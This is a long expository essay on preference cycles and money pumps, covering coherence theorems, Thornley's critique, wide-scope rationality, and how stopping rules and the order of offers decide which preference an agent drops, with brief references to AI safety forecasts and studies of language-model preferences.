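# Which preference gives way when a preference cycle is broken

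## Preference cycles, money pumps and coherence theorems

An agent has a preference cycle when its preferences run in a circle, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles interest economists and philosophers mainly because they seem to leave the agent open to exploitation. A trader can offer the agent a series of swaps, each of which it welcomes, and it ends up with what it had at the start, minus the money it paid. This series of trades is called a money pump. Many philosophers regard the possibility of a money pump as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational, and some AI safety researchers predict from it that a sufficiently capable AI will remove any cycles it has. To remove a cycle, the AI must change at least one of the preferences in it, and it could change more than one of them to do so.

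### Preferences and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "the agent prefers X to Y". The preference is strict if the agent regards X as at least as good as Y but does not regard Y as at least as good as X. If the agent regards each as at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. X≻Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y.

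An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it has A≻B and B≻C, it also has A≻C. A cycle violates this condition because the agent has C≻A instead. The cycle is written A≻B≻C≻A, and each of its pairwise preferences, A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, is called a link. Any two links fit into a ranking of the three options, but all three together do not.

Preference cycles can arise in ordinary choices. Suppose someone has won a prize and may choose between sets of plates. Set A is five lovely plates, set B is five plates of middling quality, and set C is the same five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones. The winner prefers A to B because its plates are better (A≻B), and B to C because the ugly plates lower C's average quality (B≻C). But the winner also prefers C to A because C has ten more plates, and the ugly ones can be kept as spares (C≻A), which completes the cycle. This example is a plausible guess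 about how people would choose, not an experimental result. The winner sensibly wants both a handsome collection and free plates, and different comparisons make different features stand out. Nobody can attend to every aspect of every option at once, so such inconsistencies are easy to fall into.

Some apparent cycles disappear when the options are described more closely. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. His reason is that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is the mountains, but not when the alternative is Rome. "Staying at home" therefore covers two different options for Maurice, and naming them separately removes the cycle. Broome sees a limit to this move, because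 if anyone could split an option in two whenever a cycle appeared, no preferences could ever count as cyclic. The prize-winner's cycle can't be removed this way, at least on the description above, because set C contains the same fifteen plates whichever set it is compared with.

### The money pump

Exploiting a cycle also requires that the agent be willing to pay for swaps. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another should be willing to pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to swap the less preferred option for the other. The most it would pay is its margin for that link. Suppose the prize-winner has set A, her margin for each of the three links is more than one dollar, and a trader offers her three swaps at a dollar each.

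| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Link behind the trade | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C≻A | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | B≻C | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | A≻B | $3 |

She ends with the plates she had at the beginning and three dollars less. The trader can now start again.

The example that made the money-pump argument famous dates from 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a Mr. S. who is considering three academic posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Between neighbouring ranks he prefers the higher rank, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. His department head, who knows this, charges him $25 each time he switches to a post he prefers, and can keep doing so indefinitely because the preferences form a cycle.

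The problem is easiest to see if we list each holding with the total paid so far. In the pump, the prize-winner prefers (C, $1) to (A, $0), (B, $2) to (C, $1), and (A, $3) to (B, $2), so each trade is an improvement by her own standards. But she also prefers more money to less, so by the same standards she is worse off at (A, $3), where she ended, than at (A, $0), where she started.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two conditions that the pump needs to work. The options must be combinable with something else of value, such as money, and the agent must still be willing to pay some non-zero amount for each preferred swap, whatever trades she has already made. Real agents are likely to fail the second condition. Someone who has paid three times for the same plates will probably compare her position with where she was three steps earlier and stop trading.

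### A theorem, an argument and a prediction

Writers on preference cycles often move quickly between a mathematical result about utility, the money-pump argument that cycles are irrational, and the forecast that advanced agents will not have cycles. These are separate claims, and support for one is not automatically support for the others.

A utility function assigns a number to every option, and it represents an agent's preferences if one option has a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. No utility function can represent a cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the preferences exactly when they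 are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this in 1944 to lotteries, that is, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up over all the prizes. In plain words, their theorem is that an agent's preferences among lotteries match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

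- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its comparisons never run in a circle, and more generally carry over from one pair to the next.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the agent's ranking, some mixture of the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

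Lotteries can be used to measure how far apart options are, as well as their order. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75.

Applied to the prize-winner, the theorem shows only that no utility function fits her preferences as they stand. It does not involve traders, offers or losses. In AI safety, results of this type are called coherence theorems. It is disputed whether any of them also shows that violators lose out, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any does in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

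The money-pump argument relies on these losses and on the premise that a rational agent does not pay for something it could have kept for free. The most common objection is that an agent can avoid the loss without giving up the cycle. Frederic Schick suggested that Mr. S. may "get the drift" after two trades and refuse to deal any further. In Edward McClennen's version, Mr. S. may resolve beforehand not to enter any series of trades that would exploit him.

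Defenders of the argument have answered by rearranging the offers. Suppose the agent holds A and knows all the offers in advance. The trader first offers to end the trading and let the agent keep A if it pays a dollar. If it refuses, he will offer to swap B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, he will offer to swap C for A, also at no charge. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. It foresees this, so it would accept B one step earlier, because it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore leaves it with B, and it prefers A less a dollar to B. So it pays a dollar to keep what it already has, even though it knows every offer that would follow. This reasoning depends on the agent choosing at each point only by what still lies ahead. An agent that could adopt a plan and stick to it would refuse all three offers and keep A without paying.

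In 2013 Johan Gustafsson gave a version of the argument that needs no trader. The agent chooses once from all three options, and whichever it takes, it prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what an agent prefers when three options are available. Maurice, offered the Alps, Rome and home together, can happily go to Rome. Larry Temkin and others question transitivity itself. They see no reason why it should hold when different features matter in different comparisons, as happens with the plates. Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on the options it is compared with. The argument against cycles is serious, but it needs philosophical premises that the theorem does not.

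The forecast about AI needs a different kind of premise. An early statement of it comes from the computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he had given the year before. He observed that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, wasting time and energy. Competitors have a reason to find such weaknesses and profit from them, which pushes agents towards consistency, but only where somebody is exploiting the weakness. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to go further. It would inspect its own structure for every possible vulnerability and have an incentive to remove them all, provided that this did not take too many resources. The proviso matters because a cycle that no trader exploits does its owner little harm. An agent must also notice a cycle, and be able to alter its own preferences,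 before it can do anything about it.

Evidence from language models loosely fits the forecast. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks or questions and then begin work on the one they chose. A random triple of options was less likely to form a cycle in more capable models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) covers choices between investment portfolios and reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for the small model Qwen 3 (8B) to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models and one other model.

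Wang and colleagues compared different models and did not observe an agent repairing a cycle. They found that more capable models also have stronger preferences, and stronger preferences alone can reduce the number of cycles. A model that chooses at random in pairwise comparisons of three options will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, while a model that reliably follows a ranking will never produce one. Part of the decline in cycles may therefore come from less random choice.

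Noise cannot fully explain inconsistency, however. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a test of whether a single ranking plus random error could account for models' choices. If it could, a model that picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, should pick X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Every model in the study broke this rule on every dataset, more than a single ranking with random error would allow. A model can break the rule without having a preference cycle, but the pattern is what one would expect if, as with the plates, choices depend on more than one standard of comparison.

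### Which preference gives way

Suppose the prize-winner stops swapping. She may refuse the next swap but still think the other set nicer, in which case she has overruled a preference without giving it up. Or she may change her mind about the plates and reach a consistent ranking. That change is a repair, and any preference she reverses or gives up in making it is a dropped link.

Consistency alone does not determine which preference gives way. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a money pump that exploits someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings, and notes that there are at least six consistent orderings of the toppings, any of which would stop the losses. If the cycle is A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, three of the six orderings drop one preference: A≻B≻C drops C≻A, B≻C≻A drops A≻B, and C≻A≻B drops B≻C. The other three drop two preferences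 each.

The same freedom appears in the study of how preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who ranks three brands of mustard A≻B≻C, then grows tired of A and comes to like C better. Her new preference, C≻A, forms the cycle at issue here with her old preferences, A≻B and B≻C. It does not determine where B belongs. If only C moves, the new ranking is C≻A≻B, but C≻B≻A would fit the change of taste just as well.

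If an agent with the preference cycle A≻B≻C≻A breaks the cycle, which of the three preferences does it give up, and what determines that? Training might leave an AI with a slight preference for human survival or welfare, which would take only a very small share of its resources to satisfy, and that preference might be part of a cycle. Writers on AI kindness disagree about whether an AI would go on caring about people at all, and the answer could then depend on which preference it dropped.

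## Why coherence theorems leave the choice open

### Six rankings and two cycles

Of the eight possible patterns of strict preference among three options, six are rankings and two are cycles, A≻B≻C≻A and its reverse, A≻C≻B≻A. The table starts from the first cycle and lists every combination of preferences that an agent could reverse, with utilities for the result where any exist.

| Links reversed | Result | Top option | Utilities of A, B, C |
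|---|---|---|---|
| None | A≻B≻C≻A | None | None exist |
| C≻A | A≻B≻C | A | 2, 1, 0 |
| A≻B | B≻C≻A | B | 0, 2, 1 |
| B≻C | C≻A≻B | C | 1, 0, 2 |
| A≻B and B≻C | C≻B≻A | C | 0, 1, 2 |
| B≻C and C≻A | A≻C≻B | A | 2, 0, 1 |
| C≻A and A≻B | B≻A≻C | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| All three | A≻C≻B≻A | None | None exist |

Reversing all three links only produces the opposite cycle, and a trader can pump that one by making the offers in the opposite order.

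The three single-link repairs produce very different rankings. Each puts the option that lost the reversed comparison at the top and the option that won it at the bottom. If the prize-winner reverses C≻A, she ranks the five lovely plates first and the fifteen mixed plates last. If she reverses A≻B instead, she gets an odd but consistent ranking, with the five middling plates first and the five lovely ones last.

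The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these rankings to another. If an agent uses the utilities from any row that lists them and ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences meet all four of the theorem's conditions. Even after a ranking such as A≻B≻C is chosen, the utility of B can be any number between those of A and C. If A has a utility of 2 and C has a utility of 0, an agent that assigns B a utility of 1.99 will refuse to swap B for a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, while an agent that assigns B a utility of 0.01 will accept.

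There is also a general reason why no theorem of this type could single out a link. Suppose a rule selects the link to drop using only the agent's preference in each pair, regardless of how the options are labeled. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, then A≻B becomes B≻C, B≻C becomes C≻A, and C≻A becomes A≻B, so the cycle contains the same three preferences as before. A rule that selected A≻B before the renaming must now select B≻C, because that is the same link relabeled, but it must also still select A≻B, because the preferences it uses haven't changed. Since it can't do both, selecting a link requires some other information, such as what the options are, how strong each preference is, or the order in which the agent receives offers.

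The only consistent outcome that treats the three links alike is indifference between all three options, which gives up every link. Weakening a single link to indifference leaves the preferences inconsistent. Suppose the prize-winner comes to regard A and C as equally good but keeps A≻B and B≻C. No utility function fits, since A's utility would have to be both higher than C's and equal to it. A trader can still profit from her, too. Starting from C, he charges her a dollar for B and another dollar for A, and then pays her a dollar to take C back. She accepts the last trade because she considers A and C equally good and gains a dollar, so she ends up with C again, a dollar poorer than she started.

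### Thornley's argument and the replies

The count above uses only the representation part of the theorem. Many writers on AI safety have made the stronger claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying three dollars to get one's own plates back is an example. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim states it.

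Losses do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The nearest candidate is the Complete Class Theorem, which states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent with a cycle.

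According to Thornley, the money-pump argument connects inconsistency with loss, and it needs assumptions about how agents choose. He concentrates on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, where any small bonus would create a preference. A trader might try to get this person to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. She can protect herself by never choosing an option if she strictly prefers one she has already turned down. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because it only settles choices where she had none.

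Cyclic preferences are harder to protect in this way. Thornley, commenting on LessWrong as EJT, accepts Gustafsson's point that an agent that escapes the money pump by sticking to a plan must at some stage choose against a strict preference. It will take B over a slightly worsened A when its plan calls for that, although it would choose the worsened A if it met the same pair without any history. No utility function fits both choices. The agent loses nothing, but its preferences are still cyclic, because it has acted against one of them without giving it up.

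Some of Thornley's critics think he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One reader commented that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem because it links four intuitive conditions to utility maximisation, and that by Thornley's reasoning Arrow's impossibility theorem would not really be about voting. Others prefer a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem is any result of the form "an agent that avoids a certain sort of self-defeating behaviour has a certain sort of consistency". Thornley answers that he stated his definition at the start and took it from earlier writers, and that on a looser definition the theorems exist but cannot support the argument about AI. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) uses "representation theorem" for results that assume some conditions on preferences and then prove that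 expected utility maximisation can represent them, and nobody disputes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem in this sense.

One commenter offered to supply the missing premises of the Complete Class Theorem, arguing that a money pump rules out cycles and that if an agent cannot compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction suits him. Thornley objected that the money pump establishes only that preferences are not cyclic, which is weaker than transitivity. An agent with A≻B, B≻C and a gap between A and C has no cycle, but its preferences are not transitive. Gustafsson, who has published money-pump arguments for all four conditions, made a different objection, arguing that an agent about to make its second choice has no reason to care about what it turned down at the first. Thornley was prepared to grant this as a point about what agents have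 reason to do, but he was asking what advanced AIs will do, and they might follow a policy of taking rejected options into account anyway.

Thornley seems to be right that the theorems do not contain the claim about losses, and his critics are right that arguments about losses can supplement them. Their dispute makes little difference to which preference in the cycle gives way. Suppose someone proved the strongest version of the claim, that every agent whose preferences no utility function represents will pursue dominated strategies. Then an agent that avoids dominated strategies must have preferences that some utility function represents, but a utility function can represent each of the six rankings in the table.

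### Requirements on the whole combination

Philosophers have met the same gap when asking what rationality requires of someone whose attitudes conflict. They call coherence among a person's attitudes structural rationality, to distinguish it from whether there are good reasons for each attitude. *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality* (Demircioglu 2024) begins with a smoker who believes that he ought to quit but does not intend to. On the narrow-scope view, if he has the belief, rationality requires him to form the intention. On the wide-scope view, whose best-known defender is Broome, rationality requires only that he not have the belief without the intention, so he may either form the intention or drop the belief. With R for "rationality requires", B for the belief and I for the intention, the narrow-scope requirement is B → R(I) and the wide-scope requirement is R(B → I).

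The difference matters most when the belief is a bad one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, use the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Given her belief, the narrow-scope requirement implies that rationality requires her to intend to do it. The wide-scope requirement does not imply this, and Ava can satisfy it by giving up the belief. Broome and others count this in favour of the wide-scope requirement, because adopting a terrible belief should not be enough to make a terrible intention rationally required.

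Fogal and Risberg's *Coherence and Incoherence* formulates the wide-scope requirement for preferences as a ban on the whole set {preferring X to Y, preferring Y to Z, preferring Z to X}. The prize-winner complies if she gives up any member of the set, and the ban does not specify which. A narrow-scope version would not single out one preference either. It might be stated as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, rationality requires you not to prefer C to A", but the same principle applied to the other two pairs of links would require her to drop A≻B and B≻C as well, so she would have to abandon all three preferences when abandoning one would be enough.

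Niko Kolodny, a critic of the wide-scope view, objects to treating every way of resolving a conflict as equally rational. It seems more rational for the smoker to form an intention because of what he believes he ought to do than to drop the belief merely because he lacks the intention. Kolodny argues that a requirement of rationality must reflect which attitudes a person can properly base on others, and he takes such requirements to govern reasoning rather than states of mind. Defenders of wide scope reply that separate rules can deal with attitudes formed or dropped on improper grounds.

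The objection has some force in the smoker's case, because a belief about what one ought to do is a natural starting point for an intention. A cycle has no such starting point, and any two of its preferences give the same ground for dropping the third. If the prize-winner had formed A≻B and B≻C first and then reasoned from them, Kolodny's point might count against C≻A, but then the history of her reasoning would determine which preference to drop.

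Kolodny has also asked why anyone should care about being coherent as such. On a related view, which Fogal and Risberg trace partly to him, incoherence matters because it shows that at least one of the clashing attitudes is an incorrect response to the person's reasons. The task is then to find the faulty attitude, and this may be possible in the plates case. If the ten ugly plates would only sit in a cupboard, the prize-winner had poor reason to prefer C to A. The incoherence shows that some preference is faulty, but it takes this fact about the plates to show which one. In other cases there may be no faulty attitude to find. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe someone whose reasons permit a trip to the supermarket but do not require it. If he intends to go, believes that he must get on his bike to do so, and does not intend to get on his bike, he is incoherent, although his reasons permit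 each of these attitudes on its own. Preferences that are purely a matter of taste could easily be like this.

Demircioglu defends a compromise on which moving from an incoherent state to a coherent one is always structurally rational, but how a person gets there sometimes matters too. Broome and several others accept one restriction of this kind, a requirement not to abandon beliefs or intentions arbitrarily. If this requirement also applied to preferences, it would count against reversing two links where reversing one is enough. That would leave three of the six possible repairs, but the requirement would not help in choosing among them.

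Fogal and Risberg reject the wide-scope view because they think it covers only half of the subject. A ban on cycles can explain what is wrong with a cycle, but not why preferring strawberries to apples, apples to cherries and strawberries to cherries cohere, while preferring strawberries to apples and *Star Wars* to *Star Trek* are simply unrelated. They propose that attitudes can support or oppose one another. In a cycle of three preferences, each pair presumably opposes the third, so their proposal would single out one preference only if some of that opposition were stronger than the rest.

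### A correction that leaves the cycle in place

All this assumes that the agent can see its whole cycle. An agent that sees only part of it may make a change that doesn't break the cycle. Katja Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents face some pressure to become more coherent. But Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a series of local corrections need not make an agent coherent.

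Her example is an entity with the preferences apples ≻ bananas = oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, since it prefers pears to apples and apples to oranges. It tries to fix this by giving oranges the same value as pears. The result is apples ≻ bananas ≻ oranges = pears ≻ apples, which is as incoherent as before. A trader can still give it pears for its apples, then bananas for its pears, then apples for its bananas, and collect a payment each time.

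Ranking pears above oranges would not have been enough either, because the entity started with two cycles, one through bananas and one through oranges, and this change would have broken only the second. The preference for pears over apples belongs to both cycles, so reversing it would have ended both. When there are only three options, reversing any one preference in a cycle produces a consistent ranking. But only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of strict preference among four options are rankings, so a single reversal has far more ways to end in another inconsistent pattern.

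Grace guesses that corrections like this are rarer than ones that increase coherence, but says she does not know. Much depends on how thoroughly the agent looks for conflicts. Omohundro's self-improving AI, which inspects its whole structure for weaknesses, would find both cycles if the search was worth the resources. An agent that patches only the conflicts it runs into might keep patching for a long time.

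### Whether losing money is a reason to reform

Grace also raises a more basic doubt about Yudkowsky's pizza customer, who ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. This is supposed to show that something is wrong with his preferences. But he welcomed every swap, so by his own standards he has enjoyed a series of improvements as well as losing a penny. Grace asks why he should change his preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

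Grace sharpens the doubt with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If it sells an apple for $1 and buys it back for $2, it has lost a dollar through two trades it considers even. By repeating this, it can go from any sum of money to any smaller one without making a trade it minds. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, then a loaf is worth both one apple and two. Its evaluations imply that almost everything is worth the same as almost everything else, roughly as a contradiction in logic implies every statement. The agent can then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace allows that the problem may be confined to one part of an agent's preferences, and she observes that people seem to grow more coherent over time. She wanted a version of the argument that would also hold for minds unlike ours.

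A natural reply is that when the preference for more money conflicts with the preferences about plates, the preferences about plates have to give way. After three swaps the prize-winner has the same plates and less money, so she is worse off in one respect and better off in none. Money is also useful for nearly any purpose, so almost every agent with goals will want more of it.

Written out in one line, with the total paid beside each set, her preferences are

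(A, $0) ≻ (A, $3) ≻ (B, $2) ≻ (C, $1) ≻ (A, $0).

This cycle consists of four preferences: her preference for more money and the three behind the swaps. Reversing any one of them leaves a ranking. If she reverses the preference for more money, the ranking is (A, $3) ≻ (B, $2) ≻ (C, $1) ≻ (A, $0), which the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent. Someone who enjoyed swapping and thought it well worth three dollars might have exactly these preferences, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. The reply therefore assumes something the theorem doesn't establish, that she must keep her preference for more money.

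The premise is reasonable for most agents. Everything else the prize-winner might want to buy gives her a reason to prefer more money, so giving up that preference would disturb many of her others, whereas few depend on a preference between two sets of plates. Comparing (A, $0) with (A, $3) is also easy because they differ only in money, so no second standard can favor (A, $0). The premise is weaker for an agent that has no use for money or whose preferences concern the trades themselves. In any case, according to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, many philosophers do not think the loss explains what is wrong with a cycle. They think the pump reveals the irrationality, because it is unclear why a hypothetical loss to a trader who knows one's whole mind should make anyone irrational.

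Accepting the premise does not settle which link to reverse. With the money link fixed, reversing any of the other three ends the pump. The premise gives the prize-winner a reason to change something, or at least to refuse a trade, but that reason applies equally to all three links.

Another version of the reply is that becoming consistent lets an agent satisfy all its preferences better at once. This is true of the three dollars, which she could have kept along with the same plates. But no set of plates satisfies all three preferences in the cycle, because whichever set she holds, she prefers another. Each repair solves this only by giving up one of those preferences.

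The repairs do differ in how much money the prize-winner loses. Suppose she holds A and the trader makes his three offers in the usual order. If she has dropped C≻A, she refuses the first swap and pays nothing. If she has dropped B≻C, she pays one dollar and stops at C. If she has dropped A≻B, she pays two dollars and stops at B. An agent that cared only about keeping its money would drop C≻A. But if she had started with B, the trader would first have offered A for B, and dropping A≻B would have cost her nothing.

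## How the order of offers selects the dropped preference

The prize-winner's starting option affects what she gives up under each repair, and can also determine which preference she overrules. The derivations below examine this for four stopping rules, which are rules for when an agent refuses the next trade. Each derivation keeps the cycle A≻B≻C≻A and the stopping rule fixed, and changes only the starting option or the offers. The derivations are original to this reference, except where they cite a source.

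The trader makes the same offers as in the original pump, at a dollar each: C to a holder of A, B to a holder of C, and A to a holder of B. Suppose that after refusing a swap, the agent reverses the preference it overruled and keeps the other two. This is a large assumption that a refusal alone does not justify, but it makes the results easy to compare, because the option the agent holds when it refuses always moves to the top of its ranking.

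### Never buying back an earlier option

A simple stopping rule is never to pay for something one has already held. This is a natural reading of Schick's suggestion that the victim of a money pump will realize what is happening. Under this rule, a prize-winner who starts with A swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then refuses to buy A back.

| Starts with | Accepts | Refuses | Ends with | Dropped link | New ranking |
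|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, then B | A | B | A≻B | B≻C≻A |
| B | A, then C | B | C | B≻C | C≻A≻B |
| C | B, then A | C | A | C≻A | A≻B≻C |

The starting option ends up last every time. At first the agent ranks it above one of the other two options and below the other, and refusing to buy it back reverses the first of these preferences. Longer cycles give the same result if the trader moves one link at a time. In the cycle X₁≻X₂≻…≻Xₙ≻X₁, an agent that starts with X₁ trades its way to X₂, refuses to buy X₁ back, and ends up with the ranking X₂≻…≻Xₙ≻X₁.

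A prize-winner who starts with the five lovely plates ends up with the odd ranking that puts them last. The rule also stops the trading too late to prevent a loss. When the prize-winner who started with A refuses, she has B and is two dollars poorer. As long as she still prefers A to B, she would rather be back where she began. Giving up that preference could take away some of her regret, so the refusal might eventually lead her to do so. That is a guess about psychology, and the rule does not require her to change her mind.

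### A limit on losses

Another agent might ignore what it has held before and stop trading once it has spent a certain amount. If it starts with A and pays a dollar a trade, it holds C after the first trade, B after the second and A again after the third, and then the cycle repeats. A limit of $10 therefore leaves it with C, and it overrules B≻C by refusing the next swap. A limit of $11 would have left it with B.

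| Limit | Starts with A | Starts with B | Starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Ends with C, drops B≻C | Ends with A, drops C≻A | Ends with B, drops A≻B |
| $11 | Ends with B, drops A≻B | Ends with C, drops B≻C | Ends with A, drops C≻A |
| $12 | Ends with A, drops C≻A | Ends with B, drops A≻B | Ends with C, drops B≻C |

A trader who knows the agent's spending limit can choose where it stops by setting the price. Suppose the agent starts with A and will spend at most $10. At $1 a trade, it makes ten trades and stops at C. At $2, it makes five and stops at B. At $3, it makes three and stops back at A. This works only if all three margins are above $3. Otherwise, the price may exceed the smallest margin, and the agent would refuse that trade before reaching its spending limit.

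An observer who knows the agent's preferences perfectly, but not its limit, can predict very little about which preference it will drop. If the limit could be almost any amount, each preference in the cycle has about a one in three chance of being dropped.

### Earlier answers that bind

An agent can also break a cycle without trading, by comparing one pair at a time and treating its answers, and whatever follows from them by transitivity, as settled. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study committees that rank candidates this way. Once the committee has put x above y and y above z, x counts as above z and the committee does not vote on that pair. They note that the model also fits a single leader with inconsistent judgments, whose crafty advisor decides which pair to ask about next.

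If the advisor asks about A and B first, and then about B and C, the leader answers A≻B and B≻C. These answers rank A above C, so the advisor never asks about that pair, and the leader's preference for C over A is dropped. If the advisor had left A and B until last, A≻B would have been dropped instead. In a cycle of n links, any n − 1 of them form a chain that fixes the remaining pair, while fewer than n − 1 leave all the other links open. The last link in the order is therefore always dropped. If the questions come in random order, each link is dropped with probability 1/n.

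The 1/n result holds only if all the questions are about links in the cycle. Take an agent with the cycle A≻B≻C≻D≻A that also prefers A to C and B to D. Its preferences fit the ranking A≻B≻C≻D in every pair except one, D≻A. Now ask about all six pairs in random order:

- If the question about D and A comes first or second, the agent can still answer it freely, so D≻A survives.
- If it comes third, the two earlier answers already put A above D in 2 of the 10 possible cases.
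- If it comes fourth, the earlier answers do so in 7 of 10 cases.
- If it comes fifth or sixth, they always do.

The chance that D≻A is dropped is therefore (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 1 + 1)/6 = 29/60, or about 48%. This is nearly twice the 25% chance it would have if the questions covered only the four links. D≻A is still kept slightly more often than not, even though dropping it alone would leave a consistent ranking. When it is kept, at least one other preference has to be dropped.

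*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) gives the general form of this rule. An agent considers propositions one by one and follows its initial disposition to accept or reject each, unless that conflicts with what it has already accepted. List calls this giving priority to the past. His example is a government that commits itself to low taxes and must then reject spending that it would have approved if the spending had come up first. He proves that two orders can lead to contradictory conclusions if and only if the agent's initial attitudes are inconsistent in a sense he defines. Preferences behave the same way under this rule. An agent that already has a ranking will report the same ranking whatever the order of questions, so the order can make a difference only if the agent's preferences contain a cycle.

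Binding answers remove a link only if the agent accepts transitivity before reaching the end of the cycle. Suppose the leader is inclined to accept four propositions: that A is better than B, that B is better than C, that C is better than A, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Any three of these rule out the fourth, so if he considers transitivity last, he will keep all three preferences and reject transitivity, much as Temkin recommends.

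List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the newest answer stands and the agent revises earlier ones to fit. Suppose the agent revises its oldest answer first. If the questions are about A and B, then B and C, then C and A, it drops A≻B, whereas an agent that gives priority to the past would drop C≻A. Predicting which preference is dropped requires knowing both the order of the questions and how the agent handles conflicts. According to List, priority to the past is most plausible where precedent binds, where going back on a decision would damage the agent's credibility, or where reversal would be too burdensome.

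### Looking ahead

The agent might instead know all the offers in advance and use backward induction. It works out what it would do at the final offer, uses that prediction to decide what it would do at the one before, and so on back to the start. Suppose that trading ends as soon as it refuses an offer. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) works through three offers to an agent that starts with A. At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A. At the second, it therefore faces a choice between keeping C and ending up with A, and it prefers C. So it accepts C at the first offer, because it prefers C to A and knows it will keep it, and then refuses the second offer.

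The result changes if the trader announces a different number of offers.

| Number of offers | Where taking C would lead | Option refused | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | None | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |

The same pattern holds for any number of offers. Suppose that an agent facing an even number of offers keeps whatever it has. If an agent holding A has an odd number of offers ahead, taking C leaves an even number, so it would then keep C. It prefers C to A, so it accepts. If it has an even number ahead, taking C leaves an odd number, so it would then swap C for B and stop there. It prefers A to B, so it refuses C. An agent that starts with A therefore ends with A if the number of offers is even and with C if it is odd. Fees below the margins make no difference, because the agent never has to compare two holdings of the same option.

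Announcing a fourth offer thus changes what the agent ends up with, although the trader never gets to make that offer. If the agent then revised its preferences to match its refusal, it would drop C≻A with four offers and B≻C with three. But that assumption is a poor fit for an agent with foresight. With an even number of offers, the agent refuses C because taking it would lead to B, and it prefers A to B. It is following its preferences among the outcomes it expects, and it still prefers C to A.

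Whether foresight stops the pump also depends on the trader giving up when the agent refuses. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a trader who repeats any offer the agent turns down, up to a fixed number of offers in total. The agent will accept the last offer, since nothing comes after it. At the offer before, it knows it will accept the last one whatever it does now, so accepting now means ending up one step further round the cycle, and it prefers each step to the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. With three offers, the agent accepts all three and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. With ten, it again accepts every offer and ends up with C, so the number of offers determines its final holding without breaking the cycle.

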